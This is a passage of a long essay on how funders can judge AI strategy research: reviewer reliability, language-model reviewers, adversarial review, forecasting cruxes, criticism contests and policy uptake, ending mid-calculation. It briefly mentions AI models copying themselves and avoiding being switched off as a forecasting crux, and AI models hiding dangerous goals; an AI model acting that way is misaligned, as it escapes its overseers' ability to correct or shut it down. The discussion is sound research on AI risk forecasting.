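Strategy funders usually judge plans as well as finished papers, so studies of grant review may be more relevant. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers of the same application, in either scores or written comments. One team member told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score.

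Agreement was harder to reach because the NIH had eventually funded all of the applications. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that some received money right away and others after revision. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. If quality has a variance of 1 and reviewers' personal errors have a variance of 4, reliability is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the same reviewers also read weak applications, raising the variance of quality to 4, reliability would rise to 0.5 even though their judgment hadn't improved. Pier's result is therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers can spot a hopeless proposal. But the narrow range of quality is probably not the whole explanation for the low agreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which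 the NIH had turned down, and agreement was still low on every criterion.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers about 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimates the reliability of a single review at between 0.18 and 0.29. The funder with the lowest reliability also had the smallest absolute differences between reviewers. Its applications all received similar scores, so even small differences between reviewers could change how the applications ranked.

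*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants, both before and after they met to discuss each proposal. It attributes this partly to the generally high quality of the proposals.

A funder that adjusted scores for strict and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement only slightly. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing all differences in strictness would reduce it by about 1.5 per cent. In the 2014 conference data, such differences accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores. Most of the disagreement comes from how individual reviewers judge particular proposals.

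### The Spearman–Brown formula

Another remedy is to average more reviews. Suppose that a share *r* of the variation in single scores reflects differences between works that all reviewers perceive, and that the rest is independent from one reviewer to the next. Averaging *k* reviews leaves the common part alone and divides the variance of the independent part by *k*. The reliability of the average is then

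*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single review has a reliability of 0.2, three reviews together reach 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, and ten reach 2/2.8, or about 0.71. It takes twelve to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate from the reliabilities they measured that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. The funders used about four on average.

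The formula doesn't work for the Carlsmith reviews, because all twelve are about one report and so provide no information about differences between reports. A strategy funder could estimate *r* by having three people independently score each of twenty or thirty old reports. This would be affordable, and more informative than arguing about whether strategy reviewers are better or worse than scientists.

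The formula also requires the reviewers to work independently. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after allowing for how strict each reviewer was, about half of the variation in a reviewer's score was common to all reviewers of the paper. With three reviewers on each committee, a reliability of 0.5 should have produced a correlation of about 0.75 between the committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a single-review reliability of about 0.29, close to the Norwegian figures. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and their scores converged, which would have made each committee look more reliable than it was. Biocompare reports that Pier's team found something similar with grant panels, where discussion increased the disagreement between panels. It is therefore safer to collect written scores before reviewers talk.

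### Why agreement is not validity

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting the references. The committees would always agree, but their choices would not be correct.

In strategy research, the part of the scores that reviewers have in common probably reflects both quality and shared premises. Suppose that quality accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in single scores, the outlook of the reviewers' community for another 10, and independent error for 80. A single review then has a reliability of 0.2, as before. The table shows what happens when the funder adds reviewers from the same community, or splits the panel between two communities with unrelated outlooks.

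| Panel | Reliability according to the formula | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Three from one community | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Ten from one community | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Five from each of two communities | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Any number from one community, at most | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The mixed panel's members agree less, so it looks less reliable, but its ratings match quality more closely. A funder who judged panels by their agreement would choose the less accurate panel. These shares are invented, and nobody knows how much of the agreement among strategy reviewers comes from shared premises.

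Direct tests of validity in science are not very encouraging either. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that reviewers' scores poorly predicted the productivity of funded grants, though these grants again cover a narrow range of scores. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that co-authors also disagree about the quality of their own papers, and suggests that there may be no objectively right answer.

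### Choosing experts when nobody has had feedback

A hospital can choose reviewers whose past diagnoses proved correct, but a funder of AI strategy research has to choose them by knowledge of the subject, general reasoning skill or a forecasting record on other questions. Each criterion tends to favour some conclusions. People who know the arguments about AI catastrophe best often studied them because they were already worried, while superforecasters may expect too little change.

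Subject knowledge does not guarantee agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialist reviewers to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed more, by about 15 per cent of the average. Specialists may notice more things to argue about, and they may have received the hardest applications. This is a reason to recruit more specialists rather than none, since non-specialists could agree because they all missed the same fault.

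It also helps to divide the question among reviewers, because few people are experts on all six of Carlsmith's premises. Machine-learning researchers know most about whether capable planning systems are feasible, economists and military analysts about the incentives to build them, and philosophers about whether a loss of human power would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner said that he was no expert on how the technology would develop, but he still had to give a figure for it, and that figure accounted for more of the difference between his total and Carlsmith's than any other. A funder could ask each reviewer to answer only the parts she knows and to explain the basis for her confidence, though somebody would still have to check that the answers are consistent with each other.

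### Open and paid evaluation

Most peer reviews stay private, so nobody can learn later which reviewers were perceptive. An organisation called The Unjournal tries to change this by paying experts to evaluate research and publishing the results. It has already evaluated one work close to AI strategy, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the XPT.

Publishing reviews lets readers judge the reasons as well as the verdict, and leaves a record that someone can check once an intermediate claim proves true or false. Paying reviewers may also lead to more careful reading. This would probably increase agreement only modestly, since disagreement among the Norwegian funders' in-depth reviewers was lower by only about 6 per cent of the average. But a careful reviewer may find a fault that others can verify, which is more useful to a funder than a slightly steadier average.

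Open review still doesn't provide feedback about 2070, and it can distort the sample of reviews. Researchers who depend on the same few funders may be reluctant to criticise a colleague in public. Readers can also miss reviews that aren't published, such as the economist's review of Carlsmith's report. Allowing anonymity, as Open Philanthropy did, partly solves this but hides the reviewer's record and conflicts of interest. The organiser could at least publish how she found reviewers, how many she asked and how many refused.

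### Language models as reviewers

Language models could make it affordable to collect a dozen reviews of every report, but a dozen runs of one model are not independent reviews. Averaging them reduces random variation between answers but doesn't remove the assumptions the model brings to every run. The Spearman–Brown formula would then give a reliability close to 1, for the same reason as with a large panel from one community. Using different models may help less than using different people if developers trained the models on much the same text.

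Agreement with human reviewers is the obvious test of a model that judges research, but the results are easy to misread. If single human reviews have a reliability of 0.2, one reviewer's scores will correlate only about 0.29 with the average of three others, so a model that reaches 0.29 has matched a very noisy standard. Even a model that perfectly predicted the common part of the human scores would correlate only about 0.65 with that average, and its scores would reflect the community's shared premises as well as its judgements of quality. A model could therefore beat the typical human reviewer on this test by learning which views the field favours.

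Models can also approve work that people reject, as the question-checking agents in Bosse and colleagues' system did. A strategic argument is harder to judge than a forecasting question because there is no agreed list of requirements for strategic arguments.

A funder can test a model reviewer for some biases without knowing which reports are good. She can show it two reports in both orders, pad one of them with repetition, or change the author's name. None of these changes should affect the scores much. A more demanding test is to write two arguments of the same structure and quality for opposite conclusions, such as for and against a halt to AI development. If the model consistently scores one side higher, its scores partly measure agreement with the conclusion. The funder could give human reviewers the same test to find out how many of them pass.

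## Adversarial review of strategy arguments

In adversarial review, somebody has the job or the incentive to show that an argument is wrong, whereas an ordinary reviewer gives a verdict on a report and may share the author's premises without noticing. An assigned critic attacks the report whatever she believes, while a sincere opponent already thinks its conclusion is false. In a criticism contest, a funder offers prizes to anyone who finds serious faults. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement, and ideally agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

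| Form of review | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned critic | Gaps in the logic, untested assumptions, arithmetic errors | Objections that need knowledge or convictions she lacks |
| Sincere opponent | Premises that the author's whole circle shares | Faults in the steps she agrees with, and in her own alternative |
| Criticism contest | Faults that need unusual expertise, from people the funder has never met | Faults the judges can't recognise, and dull checks that are unlikely to win |
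| Adversarial collaboration | The premises and future events on which two views differ | Mistakes that both sides make |

These are reasonable expectations, not measured results. Nobody seems to have tried all four on the same strategy report.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A funder can assign a critic at any time, but a sincere opponent may be hard to find or unwilling to help, so it matters whether an assigned critic is an adequate substitute. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the psychologist Charlan Nemeth's experiments on this question. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments attributed to other people, all of which Nemeth had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. A third either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. The dissent was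 presented either as the person's real opinion or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter, with identical wording in both cases. Each participant then listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated her own ideas from paraphrases of what she had read.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. They then tested whether knowing the advocate's real opinion would help. One advocate's real opinion matched the role, another's contradicted it, and a third's was unknown. A sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three advocates.

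The most informative case is the advocate who held the opinion she was assigned to argue. People knew she believed it, yet she was still less effective than someone who had not been given the role. Pretending therefore can't be the whole reason that assigned advocates are less effective, although Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't argue with someone who is only pretending. Perhaps people take an objection less seriously when they know somebody ordered it.

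These experiments measured how well listeners thought, not how many faults the critic found. A spreadsheet mistake found by an assigned critic is a mistake whether or not she is sincere. The results are therefore a good reason to bring in real opponents when a group needs to reconsider its view, but a weaker reason to use them for checking calculations. Nemeth also says that a challenge to a majority frees people to think even when the challenger is wrong, so a lively discussion afterwards doesn't show that the objection was valid.

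### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The XPT brought together many sincere opponents and paid them for persuading one another. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few changed their minds, even among the most active. Participants who commented on the announcement suggested several reasons. Debate took place in written threads, where a reply could take more than a week. One participant had hardly got to know their dozen or so teammates, most of whom were anonymous, and another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to one commenter, 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out. Other readers thought that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for AI risk.

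The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to give more than 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

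The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The study lasted eight weeks. The sceptics first read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, mostly events that could happen by 2030. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when the online discussion became combative. Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. The median sceptic worked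 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. But persuasion explains at most part of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The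 study had no control group who followed the news without talking to the other side, so we can't tell how much the discussions contributed.

#### How much the best crux would resolve

The best crux was whether METR, or a group like it, will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". This question would do more than any other to reduce disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the answers of the median pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues named Blake and Yael.

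| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A yes would widen their disagreement, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. They should expect to agree slightly more only because a no is more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance of a yes at 22 per cent, a compromise between Yael's and Blake's estimates. They calculate that the gap should shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 per cent. The figures in the table give 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5 per cent. The 5.35 per cent seems to come from a logarithmic measure that the researchers then applied to the gap in points. On either calculation, about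 95 per cent of the disagreement would remain.

In this example, the expected narrowing of the gap comes entirely from Yael and Blake's disagreement about how likely the event is. Yael can't expect her own estimate to fall on average, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if she is right about the chance of a yes, and falls to 20.9 if Blake is right. If they had agreed on that chance, they could not have expected the answer to bring them closer, whatever it meant to each of them. A funder who wants to settle a dispute should therefore start with events that the two sides consider unequally likely.

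Some questions would be expected to widen the gap. One is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. These included whether US economic growth will average 4 per cent and whether the government will require tests before companies deploy AI systems.

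The exact figures are unreliable. One question asked about two hypothetical incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk to 37 per cent. In the hour-long version, the median estimate would have fallen to 17 per cent, with individual answers between 6 and 90 per cent.

#### What the disagreement rests on

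Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations. They mostly reject the idea that the groups failed to engage with or understand each other, because each could summarise the other's main arguments. They call the evidence against it moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also said the other group had misunderstood them.

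The second explanation, different expectations about the years before 2030, accounts for little of the disagreement. Expectations about the longer term account for more. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. The strict definition of a catastrophe explains only part of the gap before 2100. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median was still 1 per cent for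 the sceptics and 32 per cent for the concerned group.

Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups have different worldviews. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to many other species when a more intelligent one arrived. One reader objected that trusting long arguments is only a difference in worldview if the concerned group also trusts them on other subjects, and that otherwise it could be special pleading. Another replied that predicting a break with the past requires a longer argument than predicting that things will continue.

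The first reader accepted this but thought that an argument which fails to move a group of proven forecasters is probably not good enough. This is partly persuasive, but the sceptics' arguments also failed to move most of the concerned group, and a short-range record is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100. A funder can't tell from the study which side is right, but she can learn that the dispute is largely about timing and how far to trust theory, which helps her choose what research to pay for. The result also suggests that the XPT's slow written threads were not the main reason so few people changed their minds there, since video calls and moderators did not help much either.

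### The exchanges over *AI 2027*

The best-known critics of the scenario *AI 2027* are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month the scenario appeared. They argued that AI will have profound effects but will spread gradually, as electricity did, because people, companies and laws take time to adapt however capable the systems become. MacKenzie's *Live Debate* announced a public debate for 6 May between Kapoor and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. Scott Alexander, another co-author, later wrote a long criticism of *AI as Normal Technology*.

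The written criticism worked badly, and it shows that a sincere opponent can put a lot of effort into refuting a claim that nobody made. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Alexander mostly talked past them, and that they would probably do the same if they answered him point by point. One crux for Alexander was whether AI systems will rapidly improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed this, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better designs would not remove those limits. They had also predicted that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect that evolution made people as good at forecasting as possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor had meant people with all their tools, including AI, not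 the unaided brain.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. Participants can ask basic questions in private and correct misunderstandings before anything is published.

In July 2025 Kapoor attended a workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and one of the scenario's authors. The three spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then listed eleven points on which both sides agreed. Both thought AI systems might outscore the best human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that the same systems might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also thought AI able to do virtually everything people can do would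 probably not arrive before 2029. The scenario's three participating authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for such systems.

Results that both sides expect can't show which of them is right. The joint article in Asterisk lists ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, among the benchmarks that AI systems might soon beat. If an AI system outscored the best people on it, neither side would have a much stronger argument against the other.

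Other evidence would be more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they will have been wrong if such AI is developed and deployed within the decade. An earlier sign might be how much AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts argues that this speed-up is the most important part of the *AI 2027* forecast, and that by the forecasters' own estimate it was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted by then. The two sides are also working together on measures that could distinguish between their views before the outcome is obvious.

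They also agreed on some policies, such as independent audits of AI developers, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. A funder can support these without knowing which side is right about the long run. But proposals this general are easier to agree on, and the two sides might disagree again about how much an audit should cost or what should happen to a company that fails one.

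### Criticism contests

A contest can reach critics whom a funder would not have thought to ask. In 2022, organisers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, held a Criticism and Red Teaming Contest with an initial prize fund of $100,000. They invited criticism of the movement's ideas, organisations and research, and received 341 entries. The top prizes went to detailed checks of quantitative models. Alex Bates examined how the charity evaluator GiveWell calculates cost-effectiveness, and Jennifer Lin reviewed Cotra's biological anchors model of AI timelines.

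Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest was closer to AI strategy. It offered $225,000 for essays on two questions: how likely AGI is by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrives by 2070. The judges awarded six prizes from 135 entries. One first prize went to an essay arguing that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AGI soon. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a sudden, dangerous jump in AI abilities. All six winners argued broadly for lower risk or later arrival, so the judges were willing to reward essays that disagreed with the worried view. However, they said that they did not endorse every conclusion and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

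There is little sign that either contest changed what a funder did, and no funder seems to have said publicly that a winning entry changed a particular grant or probability. Outside criticism can have this effect. In 2022, separately from the contest, GiveWell credited a critique of its deworming model with lowering its estimate of the treatment's effect. But that model fed directly into grant decisions, so correcting an input had an obvious consequence, whereas an essay on the probability of AGI has to change a funder's general outlook before it changes a grant.

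A funder could show the effect by publishing her probabilities before and after a contest. The Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went further in September 2022 and offered large prizes for arguments that moved its published probabilities past stated thresholds. FTX collapsed two months later, but even a solvent funder would have had a conflict of interest under these rules, since it could save money by not changing its mind. Independent judges would reduce that problem, but they could only decide whether the arguments should change the funder's mind.

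### When the critics are wrong

A hostile review can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts use the agency's secret information to challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, usually called Team B. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency did.

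Team B reasonably complained that CIA analysts too readily assumed that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. But its own estimates were often badly wrong. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, later concluded that nearly all Team B's criticisms had been mistaken and that its errors consistently exaggerated the threat.

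One of its arguments could easily recur in AI strategy. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that it might have deployed one secretly. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a secret system at 20 per cent, and such a system would leave no visible trace 70 per cent of the time. If there is no system, there will certainly be no trace. Finding nothing should lower the probability to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15 per cent. The possibility of concealment makes the missing evidence less reassuring, but can't turn it into evidence for the system. The same applies to citing the absence of any sign of dangerous goals in an AI model as evidence that it is hiding them.

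A funder can guard against this kind of failure by having someone review the critics too. She could also recruit critics who suspect different kinds of mistakes, since Team B's members were likely to find only the mistakes that made the Soviet Union look too weak.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Reviewers can miss most of a paper's faults, so when critics find three in a report, that doesn't show the rest is sound. Medical journals have tested how many faults reviewers catch by planting errors in papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who responded found an average of about two. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many they found.

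Schroter and colleagues (2008) repeated the test with 607 reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and about three in each of the others, and training had only a small effect. If each reviewer finds 29 per cent of the errors and all errors are equally easy to spot, three independent reviewers would together find about 64 per cent, and finding more than 90 per cent would take seven. Real errors vary in difficulty, so several reviewers would probably find the same obvious ones and miss the subtle ones.

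These figures may make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list the others. But a strategy funder often wants to repair an argument and needs the full list of flaws to do so.

A funder could test strategy reviewers by planting errors in a copy of an old report. For example, she could change a probability so that it contradicts another, misstate what a source found, or present a conditional forecast as a causal effect. The share of planted errors that a reviewer finds measures the reviewer's thoroughness. The funder should also check how many of the reviewer's other objections are correct, because a reviewer who objects to every sentence would find all the planted errors. It is fair to tell reviewers beforehand that some reports may contain planted errors. The test only covers errors that the funder can think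 of, so it can't show whether a reviewer would notice a false assumption that they both hold.

### Estimating how many faults remain

A funder can also estimate how many real faults the critics have missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. For a report, two critics make separate lists of faults. Suppose that one finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second critic found 6 of the first critic's 12, which suggests that she finds about half of all faults. Her 10 are then about half of the total, so the report has about 20. In general, the estimate is

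*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each critic found and *m* is the number in common. Together the two critics found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 faults, so about 4 remain. With such small numbers, one more or one fewer shared fault changes the result considerably.

| Faults in common | Found altogether | Estimated total | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
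| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |

The estimate assumes that the second critic is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first critic found it. But critics tend to notice the same obvious faults, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a report has 10 obvious faults, each of which a critic has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 30 subtle ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. Each critic will find about 12 faults, with about 8.4 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 17. Together the critics will have found nearly 16, so they will seem almost finished when about 24 faults remain.

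The estimate can also be too high if one critic checks the code and the other checks the history, because their lists will barely overlap even if both are thorough. False objections also raise it. If 4 of the faults on each list in the first example are not faults, and none of these are among the 6 in common, the correct calculation is 8 × 6 / 6 = 8, and the critics have already found all 8. Somebody therefore has to check the objections before counting them.

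Despite its weaknesses, the method costs little once a funder has paid for two reviews. For example, titotal and Peter Johnson both criticised the *AI 2027* timelines model, and comparing their lists of faults might have given a rough idea of how many both had missed. This would work only for faults that each found without reading the other's work. The funder would also learn more by weighting faults by their effect on the conclusion, since twenty misprints matter less than one mistaken assumption about growth.

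## Policy uptake and citation as evidence of quality

Funders also look at uptake, the use of research by decision-makers, as a possible sign of quality. For example, ministers may quote a report, or officials may copy its recommendations into law. Uptake is much easier to observe than the truth of a forecast about 2070. It is direct evidence of influence, but it is evidence of soundness only if decision-makers use sound work more often than unsound work.

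### Read, cited, used or decisive

| What happened | What would show it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An official read the report | A request for a briefing, or notes on a copy | Whether she believed it |
| A policy document cited it | The reference | Whether the writer read it or needed it |
| Officials used it | A draft that changed after they read it | Whether they would have made the same decision anyway |
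| It was decisive | Good evidence that they would otherwise have chosen differently | Whether the decision was a good one |

A civil servant can cite a report after reading only its summary, or take its main idea from a colleague without learning that it came from the report.

Carol Weiss, who had worked extensively with the US government, described seven meanings of research use in a 1979 article. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises them. Most researchers probably hope for what Weiss called problem-solving, where research gives a policymaker missing information. She thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect this even of studies that policymakers had commissioned, because many conditions must be met. Somebody must have a well-defined decision to make and the authority to make it, the decision must depend partly on information, and clear findings must arrive in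 time without offending strong political interests. AcaWiki lists eight conditions. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all eight would hold only 17 per cent of the time.

Weiss thought that research more often has its effect through what she called enlightenment, in which concepts and general ideas spread among informed people and gradually change how they think about a problem. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* cites an earlier article in which Weiss observed that officials use research more to get their bearings on a problem than to find a solution. Much AI strategy research probably works this way, so an official who worries about a race between AI companies may never have read a paper on the subject. Wrong ideas can spread the same way, and Weiss warned that sensational studies can get attention while important ones go unnoticed.

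Some kinds of policy use are almost no evidence of quality. In political use, people who have already taken a position cite research to support it. In tactical use, the findings don't matter, because an agency pays for a study to deflect criticism or associates with a famous researcher for the prestige. Suppose a minister has decided to license AI developers and asks her staff for supporting reports. The reports they cite will favor licensing, but they won't necessarily have the best arguments. A useful test is whether the ministry would have cited the same report if it had opposed licensing.

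Weiss also described research as one contribution to policy among those of journalists, politicians and interest groups, and as a product of the intellectual fashions of its time. In the second description, politics shapes research as well as being shaped by it, because political attention affects what funders pay researchers to study. A sudden rise in government citations of AI papers may therefore show only that governments have become interested in AI.

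### Counting policy citations

Overton, a commercial database, collects documents from the websites of governments, international bodies and think tanks. Its software searches them for references to academic papers and other policy documents, and matches each one to a record of the cited work. A researcher can then look up how many policy documents cite her work.

The citation count treats a reference that supports a policy document's main recommendation the same as one that appears in a background footnote or one that rejects the paper. Because think tanks count as policy sources, an author can also collect policy citations from friends at a neighbouring institute. The database can't include private briefings, classified papers or anything an official used without citing it. This is a serious gap for AI strategy, because researchers often reach officials in conversation and often publish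 on blogs and forums, which reference-matching software is likely to miss.

Policy citation counts can be tiny even for a subject of obvious political importance. Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx (2016) looked for about 191,000 papers on climate change in policy documents collected by Altmetric, an older service, and found only 1.2 per cent of the papers. A count of zero is therefore the normal result and is weak evidence about any particular paper.

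Bornmann, Haunschild and Adams (2019) compared such counts with expert ratings from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. Universities submit case studies of how their work affected the world outside academia, and expert panels grade them. Policy documents mentioned the papers behind these case studies more than other papers that the universities had submitted. But among the case-study papers, the correlations between several such measures of attention and the panels' grades were negative or close to zero. Policy mentions may therefore help to find research that had some effect, without showing how large the effect was. (The case studies were all ones that universities had chosen to show off, which would weaken any correlation.)

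Szomszor and Adie (2022), a study co-written by Overton's founder, is more favourable. It concludes that in fields such as health, economics and the environment, policy documents cite academic work often enough for the counts to be informative. Both studies, however, compared the counts with ratings of impact, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the most influential research was right.

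### How a compute threshold became law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models. An appendix discussed how a law could define these models and gave one example: any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

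Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to include the results of safety tests. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own definition. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such threshold.

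The American figure matches the paper's and came less than four months later, so the paper quite plausibly influenced the order. But neither the order nor the Act cites the paper, so a citation database would miss any influence. The match also has other possible explanations. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders had publicly suggested international oversight of projects above some threshold of capability or resources such as compute. And 10²⁶ was a natural choice for a round number above the largest existing models, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵.

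Suppose officials who relied on the paper would certainly have chosen 10²⁶, and officials who had never seen it would have had a 40 per cent chance of doing so. The match then multiplies the odds that they relied on the paper by 1/0.4, or 2.5. A reader who was 50 per cent confident that they relied on it should become about 71 per cent confident. Early drafts of the order, or interviews with its drafters, could provide much stronger evidence.

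#### Whether the threshold was right

Even proof that officials copied the figure would not show that they were right to. The American and European thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and both were adopted, so adoption can't show which is better. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so the leading models reached the European threshold roughly a year and a half before the American one. The European Act also attaches heavier duties to its lower threshold.

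President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation did not weaken the arguments for the threshold, so it was not evidence that the threshold was wrong. By the same reasoning, the order's adoption was not good evidence that the threshold was right.

Later criticism is more informative. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and algorithms let small models do what only large ones could do before. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a good example. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. The model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

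6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

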